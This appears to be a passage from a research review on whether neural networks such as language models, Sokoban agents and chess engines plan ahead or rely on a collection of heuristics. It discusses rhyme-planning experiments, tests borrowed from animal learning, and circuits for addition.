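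Maar and colleagues report a stronger result, shifting the choice of article in all 23 models, including the smallest. They asked questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart" and steered the models from one answer to the other at the end of the question. They counted any shift in the expected direction, whereas Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a model chose the right article without help. Their steering vector is also less specific, because it is the average difference between questions answered with "an eye" and questions answered with "a heart" and may contain information about the article as well as the noun. Separate associations could therefore explain this result, but not easily the effect of the "accountant" features.

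Maar and colleagues addressed this problem in a small experiment with Gemma3 27B. They used questions such as how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost, with an answer that begins "Now there". For this question, steering towards the answer 1 made the model write "is" in 93 percent of samples and "1" in 58 percent. When they wrote "is" into the prompt instead of steering, the model never answered 1, so the wrong number did not simply follow from the verb.

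The vector could still affect the verb and the number separately, and results on the other questions suggest that it sometimes does. Across all questions with the answer 3, steering changed the number to 1 in only 9 percent of cases. Steering from 1 towards 3 changed the verb in 52.8 percent of cases but never changed the number.

### Qwen's couplets

Hanna and Ameisen found much less preparation in rhyming. They gave five Qwen-3 models 985 first lines, and the largest model produced a perfect rhyme about 60 percent of the time. The larger models' circuits usually showed little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Features that detect an approaching line end later made the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. Strengthening these features made most of the models rhyme more than two tokens early.

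Hanna and Ameisen also weakened the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those from another couplet. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. They count this as forward planning, but the objection to steering at the last word also applies here, because they changed the features at the cue.

To test for backward planning, researchers removed the last word from the original line and from the line the model wrote when steered toward a new rhyme. They then had the model complete each line while still steering it toward that rhyme. The model reached the rhyme about equally often from both, so the steered line did not seem to prepare for it any better than the original did.

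The researchers did find some preparation over shorter distances. A few circuits contained a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they activated such features in children's stories, the models sometimes built a suitable phrase around the word. But even in the largest model, only about 10 percent of the outputs contained the word, remained coherent and adapted the text before the word.

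### Decodable at the line break but seldom used

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) measured separately whether a rhyme is readable at the line break and whether the model uses it there. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

Linear probes were trained on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the second line and tested on 200 others. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break did much better than one at the first word of the second line, although the rhyming word was on average eight tokens away. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a baseline based only on word frequency. The line break's advantage grew with model size, rising in Gemma-3 from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest.

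For the causal test, the researchers used pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They patched activations from the second run into the first and counted how often the model then rhymed with "fear". The table shows the results of patching all layers at one position.

| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
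|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B makes substantial use of the rhyme information at the line break. In single-layer patching of this model, the effect of the last word dropped sharply around layer 30, while the effect of the line break rose to a peak of 63 percent at layer 33.

They traced this handover to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which move information from the last word to the line break. They patched only the last word, recorded the five heads' resulting outputs at the line break, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise normal run. This produced the new rhyme in 57 percent of samples, about 90 percent of the effect of patching the whole residual stream at the best layer. Replacing the outputs of random sets of heads had no effect. The exact share is uncertain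 because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts.

For the other models, the results support the deflationary reading, on which a trace of the rhyme at the line break is not evidence of planning. As Ma and Rui point out, a model may attend from the line break to the rhyme word, and so carry its sound there, without ever using it at that position. These models produce the rhyme by attending directly to the rhyme word.

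The evidence for Gemma-3-27B shows that the trace matters, but not that it represents a future word. The five heads may only copy the sound of "fear" from the last word to the line break, where the model reads it when producing the rhyme. The experiment counted only the final rhyme, and the prompts already included the start of the second line. But Maar and colleagues steered this model at the line break and found that the resulting lines also led up to the new rhyme when they removed the first line. Together, these results make Gemma-3-27B the best candidate among the open models for look-ahead in rhyming.

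Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap between probing and intervention results outside poetry. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal. In Llama-3 8B, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted which of four animals would appear, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7. They then replaced all activations at that position with those from a prompt that led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the animal from the second prompt appeared less than 10 percent of the time. A phrase such as "a small, curious fox" does not require the model to choose the fox in advance.

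### Small models at the line break

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated the Claude experiment as closely as open tools allowed on four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. One experiment injected a word at the line break and let the models write the whole next line. In one set of 720 lines from Gemma 2 2B, 703 began with the injected word. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", starts with the injected "around" but keeps the poem's original rhyme. Across 8,640 lines from three of the models, steered and unsteered, Jacopin found no real redirection of the rhyme.

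Features chosen for their effect on the next word might miss a plan. Jacopin therefore also replaced Gemma 2 2B's entire state at the line break with the state from a poem that differed only in its rhyme word. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The two states differed, so the line break contained information about the rhyme word, but the model did not use it to choose its rhyme. Only Gemma 2 2B rhymed reliably enough for the test.

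In the stress test, when the prompt ended just before the rhyme word, steering worked only at or next to the final token, where even random features most strongly promoted their own words. An effect at just one position is therefore weak evidence of planning. The Claude result is stronger evidence because the effective position came several words before the ending. In a correction to *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), Jacopin withdrew an earlier claim to have replicated Anthropic's planning site, because the effective token there was also the last one in the prompt. Jacopin regards the new results as a boundary condition on the Claude finding, not a refutation, because the models tested are far smaller.

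### Why the studies disagree

The studies agree better on what happens inside the models than on what to call planning.

| Study | What the researchers changed | What they counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Features for particular words at the line break | The line ends in the injected word |
| Maar and colleagues | The average difference between two rhymes, at the last word or the line break | The line ends in the new rhyme, and still leads to it without the first line |
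| Hanna and Ameisen | Rhyme-sound features at the end of the first line | The line ends in the new rhyme, and prepares for it better than the original line |
| Ma and Rui | The full activation at the last word or the line break | The line ends in the new rhyme |

Maar and colleagues call planning universal because they accept steering at the last word as evidence of forward planning. Ma and Rui treat the same kind of effect as ordinary use of the rhyme cue, so they find a planning site in only one model. Their measurements hardly conflict, since both groups found that Gemma3 27B uses the line break and that the Qwen3 and Llama models do not. Maar and colleagues could steer only one other model at the line break, Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

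The conflict over backward planning in Qwen-3 is more substantial, but the two tests differ in sensitivity. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and compared the result with chance, which can reveal even a slight tendency towards the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer, so the model had a strong cue whichever line it had to complete, and this could hide a small contribution from the words in between. Their automatic search also missed some rhyme features, which may have weakened the steering. The most likely explanation is that the words leading up to the rhyme make it slightly more probable, but that Qwen still depends mainly on the cue at the end.

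Model size probably matters too. The article test and the probes gave stronger results in larger models, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which gave the clearest evidence of a planned word, is probably larger than most of the open models. But size alone does not explain which models use the line break, because Llama-3.1-70B does not use it and the much smaller Gemma-3-27B does.

Even when a model prepares for a later word, it may use a different mechanism for each task. The two heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma2 9B contribute little when the model answers questions. Maar and colleagues found that another head was important for that task. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found separate mechanisms for articles and couplets in Qwen-3, and called its planning abilities "piecemeal". They suggest that a model learns to prepare for a later word in the tasks where this most improves its predictions, and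 that a small model may lack the capacity to learn this for every task.

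## Which intervention results would favour unified planning

An intervention can distinguish between two explanations only if they predict different results. Many of the interventions on chess, Sokoban and language networks do not meet this condition, because a planner and a large bag of heuristics could respond to them in the same way.

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) illustrates the problem with research on learned helplessness. Dogs given uncontrollable shocks later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. One theory was that the dogs had learned that their actions made no difference. A rival theory was that passivity is the default response to prolonged shock, and that animals learn to suppress it when they have control. For decades, both theories predicted the same behaviour in every shock experiment.

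A test for planning needs an intervention after which a planner and a bag of heuristics would choose differently. Researchers studying learned helplessness used this kind of intervention to test whether animals learn passivity or are passive by default. They let rats end their shocks by turning a wheel while silencing the part of the prefrontal cortex involved in suppressing passivity. If animals have to learn passivity, these rats should later have behaved normally. Instead, they were as passive as rats that had never had control over their shocks, so passivity seems to be the default.

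### Making the reward unattractive

Psychologists once faced a similar question about rats that press a lever for food. A rat might press because it expects the food, or because past rewards have made it a habit to press whenever it sees the lever. As long as the rat still wants the food, its behaviour looks the same in both cases.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind regardless of whether they pressed. The researchers then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had earned and the rest an aversion to the other food. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again but delivered no food.

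The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed the lever less. Habit alone can't explain this, because these rats had never pressed it and received food they disliked. Food had to be withheld during the test, since otherwise they could have learned about the new outcome by pressing. Comparison with the other group rules out a general aversion to food as the cause, because those rats had an equally strong aversion to food that pressing had not produced.

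Measuring only one response in a sequence can still mislead. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reports an experiment in which thirsty rats learned to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. Half of the rats then immediately received an injection that made them ill, while the others received it six hours later, too late to turn them against the sugar. The next day, without any sugar, the rats injected immediately performed the final action less often than the others, but not the earlier one.

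In a second experiment, the earlier action declined only if the rats had tasted the sugar again after their illness. An unchanged early action therefore doesn't show that a rat ignores consequences, because the sugar's new value may not yet affect whatever controls that action. Balleine and colleagues attribute the decline of the final action to a direct association with the reward rather than to the rat's evaluation of the action's outcome. So even when an action declines after devaluation, the decline may not be evidence of planning.

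### A stored map and a planner

Devaluation can rule out a pure habit, but there is a further possibility between habit and planning. Suppose that move A leads to room P, which leads to outcome X, worth 10. Move B leads to room Q, which leads to outcome Y, worth 4. An agent could store what it has learned in several ways:

- A stored association keeps one number per move, here 10 for A and 4 for B.
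- A stored predictive map, called a successor representation, keeps a list of the states that tend to follow each move, and separately keeps the value of each state.
- A planner keeps only the single steps, such as "A leads to P" and "P leads to X", along with the values. It connects the steps when it has to choose.

*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* defines the map's entry M(s, s′) as the total time an agent can expect to spend in state s′ after starting in s, with later visits counting for less. The value of s is the sum of M(s, s′) · R(s′) over all states s′, where R(s′) is the reward in s′. If we leave out the discount for later visits and treat each move as a starting point, the map gives

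V(A) = 1 · 10 + 0 · 4 = 10 and V(B) = 0 · 10 + 1 · 4 = 4.

All three agents choose A. If they then learn that X is worth 0, without making either move again, the stored association still favours A because its stored value of 10 hasn't changed. For the agent with the map, V(A) falls to 1 · 0 + 0 · 4 = 0, so it switches to B, as does the planner.

Next, the experimenter restores the value of X and swaps the exits of the two rooms, so that P leads to Y and Q leads to X. The agents discover this by starting in the rooms, without making move A or B. The map's entry for A still predicts X, because the agent using the map hasn't made move A since the swap, so that agent keeps choosing A. The planner connects A to P and P to Y, which gives 4, and B to Q and Q to X, which gives 10, so it switches to B.

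This test needs the rooms because, if A led directly to X, the step from A to X would also be the map's entry for A, and changing one would change the other. An agent that uses a map could also pass if it updated the map by going over the new steps before choosing, but that would be a form of background planning.

The difference is clearest when both changes happen together. Move A then leads to Y, worth 4, and move B leads to X, worth 0, so the planner chooses A again.

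| Change | Stored association | Stored map | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | A | A |
| X is worth 0 | A | B | B |
| The exits are swapped | A | A | B |
| Both | A | B | A |

*The Successor Representation in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) reports a version of this test on people. Participants learned which sequences of states led to which rewards, and the researchers then changed either the rewards or the later transitions. People adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions, as expected if they relied on a stored map. But they also adjusted somewhat to changed transitions, which a map that is never updated can't explain. A mixture of a map and planning fits the results best.

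A planner that learns more slowly about transitions than about rewards would also adjust less well to changes in transitions. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a planner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. In a neural network, researchers could rule out slow learning as the cause by editing the stored transition directly, if they could find it.

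### Keeping the input the same

A trained network usually has fixed weights, so it can't gradually develop an aversion to X. The experimenter instead has to change what the network represents about the consequence while leaving the input alone. Heuristics also depend on the input, so they could respond to a change such as removing the pawn that makes a chess combination work, or telling a language model that X has become worthless. Schulz and Scheuber give a similar reason for intervening inside language models. If the input is the same in every condition, a model's tendency to continue familiar text can't explain why its responses differ.

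To edit a represented consequence, researchers first have to locate it, and a powerful probe might compute the consequence instead of finding it in the activations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a decoder meant to limit this problem. It extracts an agent's next ten moves from activations before and after the agent's written reasoning, while doing as little planning of its own as possible. As with any probe, researchers would still have to edit the activations to test whether the agent uses the decoded plan.

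### Changing a represented consequence

The most direct test in the example is to lower the represented value of X and see whether the network switches from A to B. A network that plans or uses a stored map would switch, but one that relies on a stored association would not.

The main loophole is that an edit may change the choice directly. Bush and colleagues redirected the Sokoban agent by writing part of a route into its activations, which is closer to inserting a new plan than to making the old plan's predicted outcome worse. In chess, Jenner and colleagues replaced the whole activation at the square of a later move. This could have changed the network's representation of the move's value, of whether the move was possible, or of a board pattern that a heuristic uses.

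Jenner and colleagues' results for the opponent's reply show why each hypothesis needs a definite prediction. Patching the squares of this second move had no comparably large effect. They suggest that the reply may have been obvious, and point out that suppressing the opponent's best response does not make the first move any worse. A network that looks ahead might then rate its first move just as highly or even higher, so the weak effect is not evidence against look-ahead. Making the network represent a reply that refutes the first move would be more informative.

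Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, came closer to editing a value. They studied three language models, with 7, 20 and 32 billion parameters, as agents in a shopping simulation and in a navigation task on a 5×5 grid. In the navigation task, the agent sees only the neighbouring cells but can refer back to what it has seen. A linear probe estimated the agent's distance from the goal after each move, treating unseen cells as free. The probe also ranked moves correctly when a known obstacle required a detour, where grid distance ignoring obstacles was misleading.

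The agents often failed to act on this information. In 34 to 58 percent of the evaluated grid states, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move but the agent chose a worse one. The opposite happened in less than 2 percent. Moving the activations along the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects on the agents' preferences.

Luo and colleagues then tried a different edit. They compared pairs of observations in which the same cell was either blocked or free, and learned how the activations shift with the values of the moves. Adding such a shift to the later layers changed the agents' preferences more consistently. In the grid, this raised the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 14 to 30 percent over 100 maps, and the 32-billion-parameter model's from 59 to 68 percent.

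This is evidence that activation changes associated with value can influence a choice, but not that value itself does. The pairs also differed in whether a cell was blocked, so the learned change may include information that the way is blocked, which a simple rule could use. Some of the improvement may also come from the grid controller, which replaced moves into known obstacles with the highest-scoring valid move.

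A direction can predict a value well and still be a poor way to change it, so the weak effect of the probe's direction does not prove that the agents ignore value, either. Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier probes on the Sokoban network gave weight both to channels that carry the plan and to channels that merely correlate with it.

### Changing many choices with one edit

If a network uses one representation of outcome X in many situations, lowering the value of X in that representation should lower the value the network assigns to every move that leads to X, however different the starting positions look. The values of other moves should stay the same. The network should switch to the best alternative once the value of X falls below that alternative's value, which might be 4 in one position and 7 in another.

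Heuristics can produce similar coherence if they share an input. Suppose hundreds of rules fᵢ take the same feature z as input, and an answer's score is the sum of their outputs. Replacing z with z′ changes the score from Σ fᵢ(z) to Σ fᵢ(z′). Every rule responds as if z′ had been the real input, although no procedure coordinates them.

Suppose a model uses separate rules to compute 226 − 68 = 158, and we change its representation of 68 to 78. A rule for results between 150 and 180 turns off, and one for a lower range turns on. A rule for a 4 in the tens place replaces one for a 5, while a rule for even results stays active. The answer changes from 158 to 148. A single subtraction procedure would produce the same change, so this coherent shift doesn't favour unified planning over separate rules that share an operand.

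One way to close this loophole is to edit a consequence while using probes to check that the network's representation of the present board stays the same. Another is to give the consequence a value it never had in training. In chess, researchers could try to make Leela represent one of its available checkmates as a loss. A procedure that compares the values of outcomes should then avoid the mate, but learned rules probably would not, because training never rewarded Leela for avoiding such a mate. A more demanding test would be to give the network a goal it never had in training and see whether it finds ways to reach it.

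The Sokoban interventions provide some evidence of coherence, because similar edits worked across hundreds of levels. But Bush and colleagues produced these levels by rotating and reflecting only 50 hand-made designs, giving eight versions of each. They also repeated the edit that closes the short route at every step, so the results don't show that the network can maintain a single change throughout the episode.

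### Moving a component between situations

A network with a reusable procedure should be able to use an intermediate result from another situation. Llama does something like this in arithmetic. When Feucht and colleagues transferred sums from ordinary additions to questions about months, Llama often turned the sum into the matching month. They had used optimisation to find the relevant subspaces for each task separately. The transfers between tasks are better evidence than successful patches within one task, because the optimisation had not selected the subspaces for such transfers.

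A transplant can also work because it carries over a finished answer. Researchers can rule this out by choosing inputs for which the expected result differs from the answers to both original questions. For example, Feucht and colleagues patch from "six months after October" (April) into "two months after April" (June). The expected answer is December, so Llama must combine the transplanted October with the two-month interval already in the question.

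The same control would work for planning. Suppose the way to X is left in one level and up in another. If researchers transplant the information that X is valuable from the first level into the second, a planner should go up, but the agent should go left if the transplant also carried over the finished choice.

A successful transplant shows only that the two situations share a representation and that later components can use it. A bag of heuristics could produce the same result if its rules relied on a shared representation. To support unified planning, the transplanted information should also affect earlier choices through the steps that connect them to X.

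### Changing a stored transition

Taufeeque and colleagues note that a search algorithm needs a representation of states, a transition model, a way to decide which states to explore, and a value function. A value edit tests only the value function. To test the transition model, researchers would change where a step leads while keeping the values of all outcomes the same.

The best single test for separating a planner from a stored map is to change the network's prediction about a later step, such as the one from P to X, and check whether its choice between A and B changes. Changing the prediction that A eventually leads to X doesn't separate them, because this edits an entry in the map, and an agent with only a map would also switch.

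In the nearest existing experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues made the Sokoban network's plan go through a wall by changing the negative activations there. Those activations both mark impossible moves and act like low values, so the experiment can't distinguish a change in where a box can go from a change in how good it is to go there. The edit also only removes an obstacle and doesn't make an existing step lead somewhere else.

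### Controls for misleading results

An edit to a plan may fail to change the network's choice because the network holds other copies of the plan. Bush and colleagues found the Sokoban plan in all three layers, so changing it in one layer may leave usable copies in the others. Backup heads in language models can similarly hide the effect of an edit. Researchers should edit all the known copies together and use probes to check that later layers carry the new value. If the choice still doesn't change, the failure is stronger evidence against planning.

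Successful edits can mislead if they create activations that the network would never produce. Activations from a real run in which the consequence has the intended value are safer, but they can still combine unnaturally with the rest of the network's state. When an experiment has to erase information, Taufeeque and colleagues' method of letting the network recompute the erased channels keeps activations closer to those in training than leaving the channels at zero.

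Steering can also overpower the mechanism it is supposed to test. Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles in Llama to ten times their normal size, and they suggest that the circles alone may not fully override later computation. A better test is to increase the steering strength gradually and check whether the choice begins to change within the natural range. Luo and colleagues measured this gradual response and compared their edits with random changes of the same size. As another control, they shuffled the training pairs so that the values no longer matched the activations.

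General damage is harder to rule out if researchers measure only whether a network stops making a certain choice. Schulz and Scheuber recommend checking that unrelated abilities remain intact. The silenced rats kept one such ability, since they still learned to end their shocks. Luo and colleagues counted invalid actions, which became slightly more frequent in some settings and less frequent in others.

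The example with A and B offers a more specific control, similar to the group of rats that developed an aversion to the other food. Lowering the value of Y from 4 to 0 should leave the choice at A, because X is still worth 10. If the network switches to B or chooses at random, the edit did something other than lower the value of Y.

### Results that would favour the bag

Removing one rule from a bag should affect only the inputs that match its pattern. If the score is Σ fᵢ(x), deleting rule k changes it by −fₖ(x), which is zero wherever the rule is inactive. Nikankin and colleagues found roughly this in arithmetic, where removing one type of heuristic reduced performance most on the prompts that matched it.

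Damage limited to some choices doesn't rule out planning, because a planner may store its steps separately. Deleting the step from P to X would then harm only the choices that depend on it. If the network uses a bag of heuristics, deleting a component should harm choices in situations that share a pattern in the present input, whereas if it plans, the deletion should harm choices that share a future step, even if their present inputs look completely different. A researcher could test this by finding a group of positions of each kind and deleting the same component in both.

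Combining two edits provides another test. Let D be the score of A minus the score of B. At first, D = 10 − 4 = 6. Lowering X to 0 gives D = 0 − 4 = −4, a change of −10. Swapping the exits instead gives D = 4 − 10 = −6, a change of −12. If the edits acted through separate rules whose effects simply add up, doing both would give

D = 6 − 10 − 12 = −16,

a strong preference for B. For a planner, A now leads to 4 and B leads to 0, so D = 4 and the choice returns to A.

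If each edit alone makes the network choose B instead of A, but the two together only strengthen its preference for B, this favours separate rules over a planner. A stored map would also choose B after both edits, but it wouldn't respond to the swap alone. A return to A after both edits would be stronger evidence for planning than a failure to return would be against it. The network may fail to return because the combined edits pushed it into an unnatural state, but general damage or a simple push towards B would not normally make it choose A again.

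### How the existing studies compare

The table applies the four tests to the studies from earlier sections. "Partly passed" means the result is consistent with planning but doesn't rule out another explanation that matters for the test.

| Test | Chess | Sokoban | Rhyme | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a consequence changes the present choice | Partly passed: patching a later move's square weakens the first move | Partly passed: edits redirect the agent, but they write in the route itself | Partly passed in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B; failed at the line break in most open models | Does not apply |
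| One edit changes many choices coherently | Not run | Partly passed: similar edits work across levels | Partly passed: injected words change many endings, but the earlier words don't always fit | Passed, but a shared input can explain it |
| A component has the predicted effect in another situation | Not run | Not run | Partly passed: in Claude, a word feature from another poem changes the ending | Passed between sums and calendar questions |
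| Changing a transition changes behaviour while values stay fixed | Not run | Partly passed: the plan goes through a wall, but value may have changed too | Not run | Does not apply |

The most convincing positive results come from addition, but addition involves no choice between future outcomes, so they support a reusable procedure rather than planning. The chess experiments connect a present choice to a future move, but they do not test whether one edit has the right consequences across many positions.

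The rhyme studies are hard to classify because a sentence has no fixed transitions. Many different words can lead to "rabbit", so researchers would have to specify which step they expect the model to represent before they could edit it. Sokoban's rules specify each step exactly, and Taufeeque and colleagues have already found many of the kernels that represent these steps.

### Crossing two corridors in Sokoban

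The next experiment that best distinguishes unified planning from a bag of heuristics would combine a value edit and a transition edit in the Sokoban network. A box would sit at a junction, where pushing it right leads through corridor P to square X and pushing it down leads through corridor Q to square Y. Only X is a target, so the network should plan to push right.

For the value edit, researchers would move the target signal from X to Y inside the network without changing the board. They would have to repeat the edit at every tick, because the network keeps receiving information from the original board. The plan should then change to "down".

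For the transition edit, the researchers would restore the target signal and cross the far ends of the corridors. Activation that the kernels would pass between the end of P and X would instead pass between the end of P and Y, and activation between the end of Q and Y would instead pass between the end of Q and X. Changing the kernels would not work, because the network applies them everywhere on the board. With the corridors crossed, "down" leads to the target, so the plan should again change to "down". With both edits active, "right" leads to the target, so the plan should change back.

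Rules that read walls, boxes and targets directly from the board would not be affected by the crossing. A simple push towards "down" could have the same effect as either edit alone, but it could not explain the return to "right" when both are made. The kernels extend a path by only a few squares per tick, so the change should take longer to reach the box when the corridors are longer. Crossing two unrelated corridors with equally large edits should not change the plan, and the network should still be able to solve the rest of the level.

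The published Sokoban experiments do not appear to have redirected a stored step to a different square, although Taufeeque and colleagues removed some kernels and strengthened others. Given their findings about the kernels, the network would probably pass this test in a simple level with one box. The result is harder to predict when one box blocks another, because the known kernels don't explain how the network handles such conflicts. Crossing the corridors in such a level would test whether the network also uses its stored steps to evaluate interactions between boxes, or relies on separate rules for them.

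## Whether heuristics and planning exclude each other

There are several reasons to doubt the proposed Sokoban experiment's assumption that unified planning and a bag of heuristics are different mechanisms. Any procedure that a network runs in parallel consists of small local operations, so a planner may look like a bag of heuristics to someone studying it neuron by neuron. A network can also contain both kinds of mechanism, or look unified in a coarse description and fragmented in a more detailed one.

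### An exact adder made of narrow rules

In an online discussion of the 2024 Othello study, one commenter compared OthelloGPT's local rules to a well-known circuit that adds binary numbers by working out all the carries at once. Column addition works out the carries one after another, so longer numbers take more steps.

The University of Maryland's *Fast Addition* derives the formulas. Column 0 is the rightmost. Let gᵢ be 1 if column i generates a carry because both of its digits are 1. Let pᵢ be 1 if column i can pass on a carry because at least one of its digits is 1. If no carry enters from the right, the carries into the next three columns are

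c₁ = g₀

c₂ = g₁ or (p₁ and g₀)

c₃ = g₂ or (p₂ and g₁) or (p₂ and p₁ and g₀).

Each term depends only on the digits of the two numbers, so it can be computed without knowing any other carry. In binary, 3 + 5 is 011 + 101. Column 0 generates a carry and the other two columns pass it on, so the last term of c₃ is true and the result is 1000, or 8.

Adding longer numbers takes more carry terms but no more layers, if a single component can combine any number of inputs. Three-digit binary numbers need 6 carry terms, and 64-digit numbers need 2,080. According to Wikipedia, circuits of this kind can add and subtract whole numbers in a constant number of layers, but can't multiply them in a constant number.

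A researcher inspecting the adder one component at a time would find many narrow pattern detectors, most of them inactive on any given input. Deleting the last term of c₃ would leave 60 of the 64 possible sums of three-digit binary numbers correct. The other four, 1 + 7, 3 + 5, 5 + 3 and 7 + 1, would give 0 instead of 8. The intact circuit adds exactly, yet removing one term causes the same kind of selective damage that Nikankin and colleagues found when they removed heuristic neurons from language models.

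One should expect any fast parallel procedure to use many rules, each specific to a pattern. These rules conflict with the existence of an algorithm only if nothing organises them.

### Rules that a short description generates

The commenter also suggested how to tell whether something organises the rules. A circuit accepts inputs of only one size, so solving a problem at every input size takes a family of circuits. *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025) explains that these circuits may be unrelated, and that some families of moderately sized circuits solve problems that no efficient algorithm can solve. Computer scientists exclude these cases by requiring uniformity, which means that an easily computable function must produce the circuit for each input size.

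The adder meets this condition. For each pair of columns, it has a term that is true when the right column generates a carry and all the columns between them pass it on. The commenter proposed that OthelloGPT's rules might likewise represent an algorithm if a short description generates them all.

A short description generates every pattern that makes a move legal in Othello. From the square being played, in at least one of the eight directions, there must be a run of one or more opposing discs followed by one of the player's own. The board has room for 672 such patterns along rows and columns and 364 along diagonals, which together are the 1,036 patterns in the Othello study.

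OthelloGPT's own rules are less regular. Its most accurate detectors for single moves missed about a quarter of the patterns, so describing those detectors would take the general rule plus a list of about 257 exceptions. The description would also have to include rules that are sometimes wrong, such as the one for A4. Description length therefore measures how closely the rules resemble one algorithm, and the resemblance weakens as the description needs more exceptions.

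The proposal is limited because uniformity is a property of families of circuits, and a trained network is a single circuit. *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* treats learned weights as nonuniform because researchers train new weights for a larger network. The Sokoban kernels come closer to meeting the original uniformity condition, since the same kernels work on boards of different sizes.

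The shortest description may also be uninformative. A short program could generate OthelloGPT's training games from the rules of Othello and repeat the training. If it used the same random numbers, it would reproduce the weights exactly, even if they contained only unrelated special cases. The description must therefore produce the network's rules without rerunning the training, which is roughly the purpose of the word "easily" in the uniformity condition.

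With that restriction, description length seems to track a real change in some networks. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113, in which sums start again at 0 after 112. It first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it suddenly solved nearly all new sums. Estimates of a network's description length usually fall with such transitions, as a compact circuit replaces stored answers.

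### A short rule that predicts nothing

Even behavior with a very short description doesn't imply planning. Richard Dawkins wrote that a person catching a ball behaves as if they had solved equations for its path. Gigerenzer and Brighton reply in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009) that players use simpler methods. With the gaze heuristic, a player whose ball is already high in the air looks at it, starts running, and adjusts their speed to keep the angle of their gaze constant. The player reaches the right place without estimating where the ball will land.

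The gaze heuristic is compact and works for many different throws, but it responds only to the current angle of gaze. A navigator that compares routes on a map of Manhattan is planning, even though its map would take a very long description. Description length therefore measures how well organised a mechanism is, not whether it uses the consequences of actions.

| | Responds only to the present situation | Uses represented consequences |
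|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | OthelloGPT's pattern detectors | One look-ahead mechanism for rook mates and an unrelated one for knight forks |
| One procedure | The gaze heuristic | Unified planning |

Whether a network looks ahead and whether it uses one reusable procedure are separate questions, so evidence for one does not establish the other. The usual contrast between heuristics and planning overlooks networks that look ahead through several separate mechanisms and networks that have a single procedure but do not look ahead. Part of the disagreement about the chess network Leela comes from this, since Leela may be of the first kind.

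### One algorithm in two circuits

Small networks that learn modular addition show how the answer can depend on the level of description. Researchers had found two apparently different methods in them, the Clock and the Pizza. Both represent the two numbers as points on a circle, but the Clock adds their angles, while the Pizza averages the points. The average lies in the direction halfway between the two points, and later neurons recover the sum from it.

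In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both circuits carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem says that you can recover a number from its remainders if the divisors share no factors. For example, 8 + 9 modulo 15 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, so it must be 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14. It also leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5, so it must be 2, 7 or 12. Only 2 is on both lists, so it is the answer.

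A prime modulus such as 13 has no suitable divisors, so the networks use waves that favour groups of similar candidates. A wave of frequency f gives the candidate k the score cos(2πf(k − s)/13), where s is the true sum. For 7 + 8, which is 2 modulo 13, frequencies 1 and 5 give these scores:

| Candidate | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.89 | −0.75 | 0.14 |
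| 7 or 10 | −0.75 | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| 5 or 12 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 6, 8, 9 or 11 | negative | negative | −1.33 |

Frequency 1 barely separates 2 from its neighbours, and frequency 5 barely separates 2 from 7 and 10. Together they separate 2 clearly from the other numbers. McCracken and colleagues use the term "approximate coset" for a set of numbers that a neuron treats as nearly equivalent, such as 2, 7 and 10.

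They also proved how many randomly chosen frequencies are enough to give a network at least an even chance of scoring the right answer above every other by more than a tenth of the right answer's score. The number is four for modulus 113 and eight for modulus 10,000, and it grows with the logarithm of the modulus. The number of frequencies in trained networks closely followed a logarithmic curve, for both prime and composite moduli.

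At the level of individual neurons, the difference between an algorithm and a bag of heuristics nearly disappears. McCracken and colleagues describe an exact version in which each neuron responds only if the answer leaves a certain remainder when divided by some number, and the network outputs the candidate answer with the most support. Nikankin and colleagues would classify each of these neurons as a modulo rule. They would call the whole set a bag of heuristics, while McCracken and colleagues would call it an algorithm, and both descriptions of the weights would be correct.

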